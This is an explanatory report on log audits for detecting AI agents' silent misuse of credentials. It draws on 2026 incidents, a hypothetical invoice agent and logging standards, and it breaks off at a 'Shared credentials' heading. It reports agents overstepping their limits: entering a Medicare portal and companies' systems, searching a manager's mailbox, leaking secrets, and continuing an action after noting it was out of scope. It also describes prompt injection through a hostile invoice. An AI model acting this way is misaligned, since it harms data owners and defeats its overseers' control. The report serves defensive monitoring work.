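# Detecting silent misuse of AI agents' permissions and credentials through scheduled log audits

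## What is silent misuse of an agent's access, and why does it look normal?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. It may read files, query databases, send email or change records, and it needs access granted by a person or organisation for each of these. Silent misuse is the use of such valid access outside its intended purpose, in a way that raises no error and that nobody recognises when it happens. Since nothing fails, the main evidence is usually in the logs that computer systems routinely keep of their activity. A log audit is a planned review of these logs, by people or software, to find misuse. Its purpose is to shorten the detection lag, which is the time from the first act of misuse until it is recognised as misuse.

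### An invoice agent at work

In a hypothetical company, the accounts department uses an agent to reconcile invoices. At 2 a.m. every weekday, the agent compares the previous day's invoices with the company's purchase orders and reports mismatches to a clerk.

The agent starts each run by logging in with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, certificate or token. This agent uses a secret key. The company's login service checks the key and issues a token, a credential that grants stated access, usually for a limited time (here one hour). Every token has a scope, the set of actions it permits. In practice the scope is a list, and engineers also call each entry a scope. The invoice agent's list has five entries: read the invoice folder, read the supplier and order tables, mark an invoice as matched or disputed, export a table to a file, and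 use the office mail system. The agent needs the export entry to prepare a file for the tax adviser once a quarter. Because the agent acts on the clerk's behalf, its access is delegated access.

The agent then makes tool calls, each a single request to a tool. A clean invoice takes three calls: read the file, look up the order, and write "matched". A disputed invoice may take a dozen as the agent searches for a missing order or a corrected version. At 300 invoices a night, the agent makes about 1,000 calls. The run ends with a summary email, which the clerk reads without ever seeing the calls.

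The calls do leave records. The login service logs when it issues a token and to which network address. The folder, the database and the mail system each log the requests they receive. The software that runs the agent keeps a trace of each task, an ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results. After some weeks, the company can use these records to draw up a baseline, a description of normal activity to compare new activity against.

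### Four kinds of misuse

Suppose an outsider gets hold of the agent's key, logs in as the agent, receives an ordinary token and reads the supplier table. Nothing in the request reveals the intruder. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has such a key can use it, and the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from an intruder. The login record would differ, showing a token issued at an odd hour or to an unfamiliar address. A better sign is that the database would record queries with no matching agent trace, because the company's own agent never ran. An intruder used a key belonging to METR, an AI research organisation, for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in model credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

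An attacker can misuse an agent's access without stealing a key by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, an invoice might include a sentence telling the agent to export the supplier table and email the file to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the login record looks normal because the key, time and source address are all as expected. But the trace of the agent's actions shows an export and an email to a new recipient immediately after it read that invoice.

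An agent can also exceed its task with nobody steering it. Suppose one invoice has no purchase order. The agent was given permission to use the mail system so that it could send the summary, but that permission also lets it open mailboxes. It searches the purchasing manager's mail, finds an informal "go ahead" and marks the invoice as matched. The clerk gets a clean summary. Only the mail system's log would differ, because it would show the agent reading a mailbox it had never opened before, and the trace would contain no outside instruction to explain this. An agent can also overreach knowingly. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports, from a METR investigation, that during tests at OpenAI one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that an action lay "outside intended scope" and then favoured continuing.

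Access left over from finished work is the hardest of the four to notice. Last winter the company issued the agent a second key for a one-off clean-up of suppliers' bank details. The clean-up ended in January, but nobody revoked the key. In May a colleague found it and used it to pull bank details for another project. Each call, taken alone, was the kind the key was issued for. But the key's history was unusual, with four months of no logins followed by sudden activity that matched no open task.

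These cases can overlap, since an outsider may well find the old key. OWASP (2025), a software-security project that publishes lists of common risks, sorts them by weakness, with separate entries for agents redirected by hidden text, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privilege. Log reviewers will find it more useful to sort cases by which record would look different, because a reviewer who checks only logins will miss both the hostile invoice and the search of the manager's mail.

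### Why access control cannot settle the matter

Access control relies on two checks. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that identity is allowed to make it. In all four cases, the company's systems would perform both checks correctly and allow the request.

Silent misuse can look normal because a permission covers an action, whatever the purpose of the task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe an agent that may both read and export records because the organisation needs each for some piece of work. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, an export would be out of place, but a credential check would still pass it, because scopes define what the software may ever do, not what a particular request requires. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a scope that permits sending email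 but cannot specify the recipient, the task or limits on content. They add that harm can come from combining calls that are each acceptable alone, as when an agent reads data it may read and then sends it with a tool it may use.

A successful result doesn't prove that the agent acted properly either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a permission, which allows one specific operation, from a grant, which gives an agent part of a user's authority for a task under stated conditions. There may be several ways to reach the same result, and some go outside the grant even though every step is permitted, as the search of the manager's mailbox did.

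An obvious reply is to write the grant down and enforce it. Zhu and Wang built a gateway that does this. It derives a short-lived certificate from the user's request and checks each proposed call against it, under the rule

$$P_{\text{session}}(u) \preceq P_{\text{static}}(a)$$

Here *u* is the request, *a* is the software that holds the credential, and the sign means "no more permissive than", so a request can narrow the standing permissions but never widen them. In 306 trials with language models on synthetic tasks, no unsafe action ran to completion. The gateway still accepted unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates between 9% and 27%, and the step that removed those drafts also prevented a good deal of useful work. The rule guarantees only that the agent stays within its standing permissions. Whether it stays within the request depends on how well the certificate captures what the user wanted,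 and "summarise and send the report" leaves much to interpretation. Narrower permissions therefore reduce the opportunities for misuse, but someone still has to compare what the agent did with what the task required.

### Why agents are harder to watch than fixed software

Companies have run unattended programs for decades under service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program rather than a person. A payroll script makes the same calls in the same order every month, so a new call stands out. Zhou and Zhang write that in conventional software, the code fixes the paths between calls. An agent works out its path at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside content. The invoice agent did something new when it opened the manager's mailbox, but it also does something new whenever it opens a folder for a new supplier, so novelty alone is a poor sign of misuse.

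The variety of an agent's actions also makes it hard to limit its permissions in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) leave open how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's abbreviation for "super intelligence"), lists the work as soliciting comments, so an answer is still some way off.

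The volume of calls also makes misuse hard to spot. The hostile invoice causes two extra calls in a night of about 1,000. At five seconds per call, a person would need almost an hour and a half to read one night's calls from one agent.

Misuse can also look normal when an agent acts under a person's identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent receives some of the clerk's rights and is indistinguishable from the clerk to any system that accepts the token. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the clerk and the agent. If the company chose impersonation, the database log would show the clerk exporting the supplier table at two in the morning, and an auditor could not tell from that log whether a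 person or an agent did the export. The arrangement may also change within one task. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, gives the example of an agent that enters a user's email through the human login, then reaches the calendar through a separate connection between the two systems, using a different type of credential.

### Permission review, live alerting and log audit

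A company that claims to "audit its agents" may be doing any of three rather different things.

A permission review examines which permissions exist and whether anyone still needs them. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends automated analysis to find unused permissions, along with periodic reviews in which people judge whether upcoming work will need them. Such a review would probably have caught the leftover key in February. It would not have caught the export of the supplier table, and it might even have led reviewers to keep the permission that allowed the export, because usage data records a misused permission as being in use.

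Live alerting software watches events as they happen and warns when one matches a rule. AWS wants an immediate alert whenever somebody changes an agent's permissions, which is sensible, but none of the four kinds of misuse requires such a change. Other rules screen the text that goes into an agent and the data that comes out. In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*, Steve Wilson of Exabeam, a company that sells behaviour monitoring, says these rules have some success but warns that hostile instructions come in too many languages and formats for pattern-matching to keep up. He prefers to compare an agent's behaviour with its own past. Live alerting software also has to judge each event before the rest of the run has happened. When the invoice agent exports a table, the software cannot take into account the email to a stranger that comes later.

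A log audit reviews what the agent has already done. The auditor has the whole trace, can compare it with the task, and can use information that arrived later, such as a supplier's complaint. A record or trace that the audit marks for closer review is called a flag. Because the audit happens afterwards, the data may have left the company long before anyone looks. The three activities are easy to confuse because they can draw on the same logs. For example, AWS also bases its permission review on stored activity data, but the purpose is to decide whether a permission is still necessary. A log audit checks whether each use of that permission was proper.

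### How common are the conditions for misuse?

Figures from 2026 give some idea of how much access is available to misuse. They come from vendors that sell products to address the problem, and they measure the opportunity for misuse more than how often it happens.

1Password, which makes password and access-management software, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Atwell reports that agents access unapproved data at 41% of the organisations, and that across types of data they access roughly twice as much as they are approved to. The chart behind the second claim compares what agents are approved to access with what they can access in practice, so it is better evidence of what they could access than of what they did. Forty percent of the developers leave an agent's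 access active after its task ends, and 47% had seen an agent take an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content.

These findings reflect what employees believe about their own firms, but 71% reported gaps in their knowledge of which agents use credentials. Half of those who called their company's approach "highly secure" reported the same gaps. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about which systems agents are accessing. The 41% could therefore be too low, or it could be too high if respondents assumed the worst.

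Arrakis Security examined agents directly instead of surveying people. Its report, as summarised by Help Net Security, covers thousands of agents in customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days, but their credentials and connections stayed in place. The 60-day figure may overstate disuse, because an agent that prepares a quarterly file would count as dormant for part of every quarter. The 180-day figure avoids this problem for agents that run more often than twice a year, so it is more reliable. The sample consists of one security firm's customers, who may not resemble companies in general.

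A second vendor, Token Security, found much the same pattern in a narrower group. Its research found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation but still had working credentials, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026). The two vendors' percentages are not comparable because the first vendor counted agents that had stopped running, not chatbots that had never been used. Both chief executives say that these agents often have no clear owner, so nobody checks whether they still need access.

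## How long has misuse gone unnoticed, and who found it?

Published accounts of six cases allow at least a rough estimate of how long the misuse went unnoticed. The organisation that ran the agent and the one whose systems it entered often learned of the misuse at different times, so each discovery date below is labelled with the party it applies to.

| Case | First misuse | Recognition | Detection lag | Who noticed, and from what |
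|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider uses a key stolen from METR | March 2026, day unknown | Date unknown (METR) | About 3 weeks | METR, from a rise in model usage that no evaluation explained |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 (OpenAI) | Up to 55 days | OpenAI, from records of past training and evaluation runs |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies during a test | May 2026, days unknown | Late July 2026 (Google) | 7 to 13 weeks | Irregular, the firm that ran the test, told Google |
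| Coding assistant exposes passwords | Unknown | Unknown | About 3 weeks | The assistant, in the output of a session that a vendor's product was monitoring |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Up to 5 days; 9 days | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations during tests | April 2026, day unknown | By 30 July 2026 (Anthropic) | Up to 4 months | Irregular says it notified all the AI companies concerned in late July |

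The dates in the last two rows come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack and Anadolu Agency's July coverage of Anthropic. Where the table has "by" or "up to", someone may have recognised the misuse before the first recorded date.

### METR: a theft that looked like ordinary work

METR runs large evaluations of AI models, some before release, and sends those models a huge number of requests. In March 2026, an intruder stole a key to publicly available models and used up about $600,000 of METR's model credits in three weeks. A researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, outside METR's own infrastructure, to run agents there, according to the account METR (2026) published at the end of August. METR lost no money because the model's developer had provided the credits for free.

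METR gives three reasons for not noticing. First, its staff were used to heavy traffic. Model providers reject requests that arrive too fast, and staff saw so many of these rejections during large evaluations, often spurious, that they had stopped treating them as a sign of high usage. Second, METR's internal usage dashboard did not show the rejected requests to every user. Third, the credits were free, so cost did not limit their use, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on this type of key.

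The third reason probably deserves more weight than it gets, because a paying customer can also notice misuse from the bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 somebody misused its key for roughly two days and ran up a bill of about $82,000. That is around $41,000 a day, broadly similar to the $29,000 or so a day at METR. The company could not mistake a bill 455 times its normal monthly spending for ordinary use, whereas similar spending at METR could pass for another evaluation.

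METR's staff eventually realised that no evaluation accounted for the increase in usage. They traced it to the researcher's server, revoked all of the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server and alerted the AI company. METR does not say when staff realised this, so the three-week lag is based on the assumption that the attacker kept using the key until METR cut off access. An outside security firm, Calif, confirmed METR's findings and independently assessed the damage. Neither investigation found that the attacker had got beyond the one key.

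The changes METR made afterwards correspond fairly closely to its reasons. It added spending alerts to keys where possible, began monitoring for unusual key use and worked to get rid of "noise" alerts. But METR found the theft by simply comparing the usage it could see with the work it knew it was doing, which it probably could have done in the first week.

### The Medicare portal: eight weeks in OpenAI's own records

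In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

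The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health statistics institute. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. There it gained non-public access, ran commands and retrieved internal files. This happened on 18 June US time, which was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

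The agent got into the portal without an account or password, so for Services Australia this was an intrusion rather than credential misuse. For OpenAI, the agent had exceeded its task using tools and internet access that OpenAI had provided. Only OpenAI had a record of the task to compare with the agent's actions.

Nobody at OpenAI made that comparison in June. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs to find other organisations its agents had affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team was documenting the incident by 12 August, 55 days after the access, following a review of billions of runs.

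OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The agency had gone 12 weeks without knowing of the breach, and learned of it from the company whose agent was responsible. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might not have come to light without the email.

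OpenAI has not defended the delay. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the company should have handled its response better. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Partial information has its own risks, though. In the email, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing document for the minister on 18 September. But the statement that OpenAI published on 28 September, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the 18 days between the email and the statement, or it may have used the word more broadly in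 the statement. Either way, OpenAI's account of the incident was still changing a month and a half after its security team first recorded it, which a single recognition date doesn't show.

The same review identified three other Australian sites that are harder to classify. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, an agent obtained configuration details and operational logs by using a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. In Victoria, agents found an exposed key to a health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's policies. At the national health statistics institute, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they did download appears to have been public.

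A reviewer could read every tool call in the Victorian case and still not know whether it was misuse. In cases like this, the detection lag has no clear end, because the organisation that holds the trace does not know the data owner's rules.

### Gemini: a test that reached real companies

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In May 2026, it asked Google's Gemini to retrieve information from a made-up organisation. The organisation happened to share its name with a real company, and the test environment, which Irregular had meant to isolate, was connected to the internet. Gemini entered the real company's system. It later entered the systems of two other companies, using working credentials it had found in public online repositories. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* gives this account, following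 a report in The Wall Street Journal.

Irregular told Google in late July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already public. An Irregular spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* said the firm had notified all the relevant AI companies at about that time. These accounts don't give the exact days in May when the misuse happened, so the lag before Google knew can only be put at 7 to 13 weeks. They also don't give the date when Irregular itself recognised the problem.

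Google's defence of the model makes this lag look worse. Heather Adkins, the company's vice-president of security engineering, said that "the model stopped" in all three instances, and Google says it did so on realising that it had reached real companies. If that is right, the trace of each run should show the agent abandoning its task partway through a test because the target was real, which a reviewer could easily have flagged. Yet at least seven weeks passed before Google heard of it.

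A commentary in SC Media argues that the two cases with found credentials weren't really about AI, because somebody had left a valid credential in a public place and never revoked it, so anyone could have used it. This reasonably explains how the agent got in, but not the delay in detecting the misuse. The companies' login systems would have accepted the credentials as genuine, and only the test records could show that the user was an AI model looking for a fictional business.

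### A coding assistant in ten sessions

The last case is smaller and less well documented. It comes from NordLayer, a security company with a product for monitoring how staff use AI tools. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* retells it without naming the customer or giving dates.

An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token it needed. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it collected all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

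The assistant eventually wrote that it had "leaked secrets" into the session's output and advised replacing them. Anyone who read that message would have had evidence of the leak and known how to fix it. But the same thing might have happened in the next session, because these assistants do not retain rules between sessions, according to Vakaris Noreika, a security expert at NordLayer.

Whether this counts as misuse depends on how the term is defined. The assistant had permission to open the file and a good reason to do so, and there is no report that anyone used the exposed passwords. It went outside its purpose only by reading the whole file instead of just the part it needed. The account comes from a company that sells the monitoring product, and outsiders cannot check it. It is better evidence that such a pattern can repeat for weeks than of how often that happens.

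### Was the evidence missing, unread or misjudged?

Misuse can go unnoticed for a long time for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If nobody recorded the activity, more frequent audits would be useless. If the records existed but nobody looked at them, an audit schedule is the obvious remedy. If someone looked and drew the wrong conclusion, the reviewer needs better context, such as a list of the work the agent was supposed to be doing.

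METR staff knew about the errors but mistook them for the usual noise. The gap in the dashboard made this worse by hiding the rejected requests from some staff, so the METR case is also partly one of unread evidence.

OpenAI had records of the Medicare incident all along and found the incident in them once it had a reason to search. Services Australia also had logs, which its security team reviewed in September to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. It is unclear whether those logs contained anything in June that a reviewer should have caught. The agent had come in through a public reporting page, where requests from strangers are normal.

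In the Gemini and coding-assistant cases, too, it seems that nobody read the evidence in time. In both, the agent reached a conclusion that would have shown a reader what was wrong, although for Gemini this relies on Google's description of why the agent stopped.

The evidence existed in all six cases, but this is hardly reassuring, because misuse that leaves no record has little chance of getting into any table. Records can also be lost by accident. OpenAI's status page says that a configuration error during a migration in November 2025 caused it to drop some of the audit-log events it publishes for business customers. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of log events. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem. There is no suggestion of misuse in that period, but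 a customer looking for misuse through the affected part of the service would have had a gap of up to three months in the records, with nothing in the log to mark it.

### Who raised the alarm

Hugging Face stands out among the organisations whose systems the agents entered because it noticed the attack itself. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, emphasised this when she objected to OpenAI's description of the affair as a partnership. Services Australia found out from OpenAI, and the three companies in the Gemini case found out from Google. Neither Google nor Irregular has identified those companies, so nobody else can check whether they had already noticed anything.

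The organisations that ran the agents were little better at finding misuse on their own. Google learned of it from Irregular. OpenAI found the Medicare incident without a tip-off, but only in a review that it began because of Hugging Face. METR is the clearest example of an organisation recognising misuse from its own data with no outside prompt, though METR doesn't say what made somebody look.

Two months later, in May 2026, METR did rely on outsiders. Someone warned it that hackers were targeting its systems, and an independent researcher then reported a flaw in a public service that could have given an attacker access to unpublished evaluation data. METR had taken the service down during its first response to the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. It believes the hackers never found the flaw either, so this was a near miss with no detection lag.

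In four of the six cases, someone other than the agent's operator raised the alarm or prompted the search: Medicare, Gemini, Hugging Face and, if the vendor's product counts as an outsider, the coding assistant. Six cases are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that an organisation should make it easy for outsiders to report problems, and should read what they send. Services Australia had a public address for such reports and checked it daily, which is why OpenAI's email waited only 36 hours.

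### Recognition is not disclosure

Press reports often date an incident by its announcement, so readers can easily confuse how long misuse went unnoticed with how long it went unannounced. The two periods can differ greatly. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) appeared on 19 September, about four months after the test it describes. Google had known about the incidents for at least seven weeks by then. It considered public disclosure unnecessary because no damage had occurred, and compared the incidents to the work of researchers who report weaknesses for a reward. It confirmed the story on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

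The Medicare case was public by 24 September, 98 days after the access, when Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) appeared. OpenAI was unaware of the access for up to 55 days. It then knew for 29 days before emailing Services Australia, and the public heard nothing for another 14. An audit at OpenAI could have shortened only the first of these periods. The second was more than half as long and left Services Australia with an open vulnerability.

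METR disclosed the misuse publicly at least four months after recognizing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* dates METR's post to 31 August, and the thief had started in March. METR had told the affected AI company much earlier, as part of its response, so the delay in publishing did that company little harm.

### Why the table cannot give a typical lag

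The table includes only misuse that was discovered and made public, so the month or two in the middle of the table is not a reliable estimate of how long misuse of agents usually goes unnoticed.

The table can include only misuse that someone has already discovered, which limits how long the lags can be. A case that began on the same day as the Medicare breach could be in a list drawn up on 7 October 2026 only if somebody recognised it within 111 days. Any cases from the same month with longer lags are still in logs that nobody has read. Some may yet emerge. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Any misuse from that month that it has still to find will have gone unnoticed for at least ten months, more than twice the longest lag in the table.

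Even when companies find misuse, they may not disclose it. Google would have kept the Gemini case private if a newspaper hadn't asked about it. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by the time of the October hearing, according to Information Age. Even if many of those notifications concern harmless activity, six cases are a small part of what the AI companies have already found.

Short lags can also go unreported, because a company that catches a misused key the same afternoon will usually replace it and say nothing. These cases therefore can't show whether the true typical lag is longer or shorter than the ones in the table.

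The cases are also not independent. OpenAI searched its old runs because of the Hugging Face attack, and Irregular informed Google shortly after that attack became public. Without it, the table would be shorter and the Medicare breach might still be unknown. Most of the cases come from AI developers and testers, who keep detailed records of agent runs because they study them. An ordinary company with an agent that handles invoices may keep far fewer records, and so have less to search.

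A larger sample is available for a related measure, how long an exposed credential remains usable. GitGuardian, which scans public code for leaked credentials, found that 64% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to the commentary in SC Media. Most of the owners had therefore gone about four years without revoking a credential that anyone could have found, so revocation would not have stopped anyone who was quietly using one. The figure doesn't measure how long misuse went unnoticed, because many of the credentials may never have been misused. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells a remedy for the problem.

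## What must be logged, and how can the record be trusted?

An auditor can find misuse only in what some system recorded. When the invoice agent makes a tool call, up to three systems may record it, but each leaves out something the auditor needs.

### Three records of one call

The trace is usually the only record that contains the task, the text the agent read and, sometimes, the model's written reasoning. It covers only what the agent's own software did, so it doesn't show an outsider using the agent's key from another machine. It is also the record closest to the agent, so an agent that can change files on the machine it runs on may be able to alter it.

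The service that controls access also keeps a log. In some companies this service is an identity provider, such as the invoice agent's login service. Its log records who obtained each token but not what the holder did with it, so one entry may stand for 1,000 calls. Other companies also run a tool gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each call. A gateway can log every call that passes through it, but if the agent's key also works directly on the database, anyone holding the key can bypass the gateway and its log.

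Finally, the system the agent reaches, such as the database or the mail server, logs the requests it receives. These logs are the best evidence of what happened, including how many rows the database returned from the supplier table. They normally have no field for the task, and if the agent impersonates the clerk, they show only the clerk's name.

An auditor learns more by comparing the three. The table covers the case where the company has a gateway and the call was for the database.

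| In the trace? | In the gateway log? | In the database log? | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The call happened as recorded, though it may still be outside the task |
| No | Yes | Yes | Somebody used the credential outside the agent's software, or part of the trace is missing |
| No | No | Yes | Somebody went around the gateway with the agent's key or a forgotten one |
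| Yes | No | Yes | The agent itself went around the gateway, or the gateway lost a record |
| Yes | Yes | No | The gateway refused the call, the call failed on the way, or the database log is incomplete |
| Yes | No | No | The call never left the agent's machine, or the trace is false |

Most of these mismatches have an innocent explanation, so a mismatch is only a reason to look closer. Matching logs don't rule out misuse either, because all three record the export when the agent follows the instructions in the hostile invoice.

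The comparison works only if the auditor can tell which log lines belong to the same call. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* recommends giving each agent run an identifier and passing it through every system the run uses. If an agent reads a user's Google Drive, an auditor could then connect the user's original consent, the permissions granted, the retrieval or renewal of the token, the agent's run and the file it opened. Auth0 sells identity software, but the advice doesn't depend on its product. But a company often can't make an outside service record its run identifier. The auditor must then match entries by time, credential and file name, which becomes unreliable when several agents are busy at once.

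### One complete record

A tool gateway is a good place to write the main record, because it handles both the request and the answer. For the export that the hostile invoice triggered, a complete record might look like this:

```
{
  "time":            "2026-10-06T02:14:09.412Z",
  "sequence":        614,
  "run":             "run-20261006",
  "task":            "reconcile invoices of 5 October (schedule 12)",
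  "agent":           "invoice-agent, version 3.2",
  "on_behalf_of":    "clerk-0071",
  "credential_id":   "key-19, token-8c41",
  "tool":            "export_table",
  "arguments":       {"table": "suppliers", "format": "csv"},
  "policy_decision": "allowed by rule 4, policy version 31",
  "result":          "success, 2140 rows, file-5583"
}
```

The task description in the log should come from the schedule or request that started the run. If the agent writes it instead, an agent that has drifted from its assigned task will describe the work it drifted into, and the auditor will have no independent description to compare that work with.

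The credential identifier is a label for the key and the token. The record must never contain the secret itself, because anyone who can read the log could then log in as the agent. An auditor can still use the label to find every use of key 19, or to notice that key 7, left over from last winter's clean-up, is in use again.

The policy decision shows which version of which rule allowed the call, since the rule may have changed by the time of the audit. Refused calls need a record as well. If the company requires a person to approve certain actions, the record should show who approved them and when. Auth0 suggests reserving approval for actions such as exporting customer data, sending money or deleting files, because checking every calendar lookup would slow the work down for little benefit.

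The logged result should show what the call did. "Success" alone would not distinguish an export of two rows from one of 2,140. A file identifier lets the auditor trace the export to the email in which it was sent.

This record still doesn't show why the agent exported the table. To find out, the auditor needs to know what the agent had just read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that an application should log the identity and origin of each document it retrieves, together with a hash, a short value computed from the document's content. With these in the trace, the auditor could find the hostile invoice and confirm that nobody had since replaced it with a harmless version. Theirs is a position paper, and it proposes logging much more than a small accounts department is likely to keep.

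### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

A company can take some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes agreed field names for monitoring data so that software from different makers produces comparable records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists field names for agents' spans, which are timed records of single operations.

The conventions have grown quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists what each release added, including details of tool calls, then calls made through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools), and later whole workflows. In an OpenTelemetry example, a model calls a weather tool for Paris, and a shared identifier links the call to the result, "rainy, 57°F". The same kind of identifier would link the invoice agent's query to the rows it returned.

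A company that adopts OpenTelemetry's conventions may record less than it expects by default. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the chat history, which includes tool arguments and results, opt-in. Unless someone turns on content capture, the log may show that an agent called the export tool but not which table it exported.

The conventions also barely cover authority. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* observes that the fields for an agent's identifier, name and version show a developer which software ran. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether it kept to them, which the conventions leave out. The invoice company would therefore have to add its own fields for the clerk and the policy decision.

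Greptime reports that the agent and MCP conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, warns companies not to assume that the names are final. For example, one release renamed the field for the model's provider. Anyone searching a year of logs has to look for both names, which is much easier if each record includes the version of the conventions it follows.

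### Naming both the person and the agent

The record above has separate fields for the agent and the clerk, so the gateway has to read both identities from the token. The OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, provides a way to do this.

The agent sends the login service two tokens. One, which the standard calls the subject token, represents the clerk. The other, the actor token, represents the agent. The agent can also name the system it wants to reach and the scope it needs. The login service validates both tokens, applies its policy and issues a new token, whose contents might include:

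```
{
  "sub":   "clerk-0071",
  "act":   {"sub": "invoice-agent"},
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.read"
}
```

Here "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" is the agent using it. A database that copies both into its log can show that the invoice agent read the supplier table for clerk 0071. If the database copies only "sub", its log leaves out the agent, even though the token names it.

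The clerk is asleep when the agent runs, so the company's software has to rely on a permission the clerk gave earlier. The login service should record when the clerk gave that permission. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the clerk approved this use last week or approved a different agent three years ago.

The standard doesn't guarantee that the agent's name will appear. Jones and colleagues make the actor token optional, and the login service need not issue a token with both names. They also describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Revoking the clerk's original token may therefore leave the agent's token working until it expires. The login service should log the identifiers of the old and new tokens together, or an auditor may be unable to connect them.

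Logging gets harder when one agent hands work to another. The standard allows an "act" entry to contain an earlier one, so a token can list a chain of agents. But it has no interoperable rules for preserving and checking that chain across several exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). That draft proposes six variants, which differ in how much of the chain each system sees and whether it can verify what it sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would have every token separate three identities that are easy to confuse: the registered application, the person who authorised the work and the agent that did it. Both are drafts by individuals, and McGuinness's lapses on 1 November 2026. Until something like them becomes a standard, a company with several cooperating agents would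 do well to log every exchange itself.

### Shared credentials

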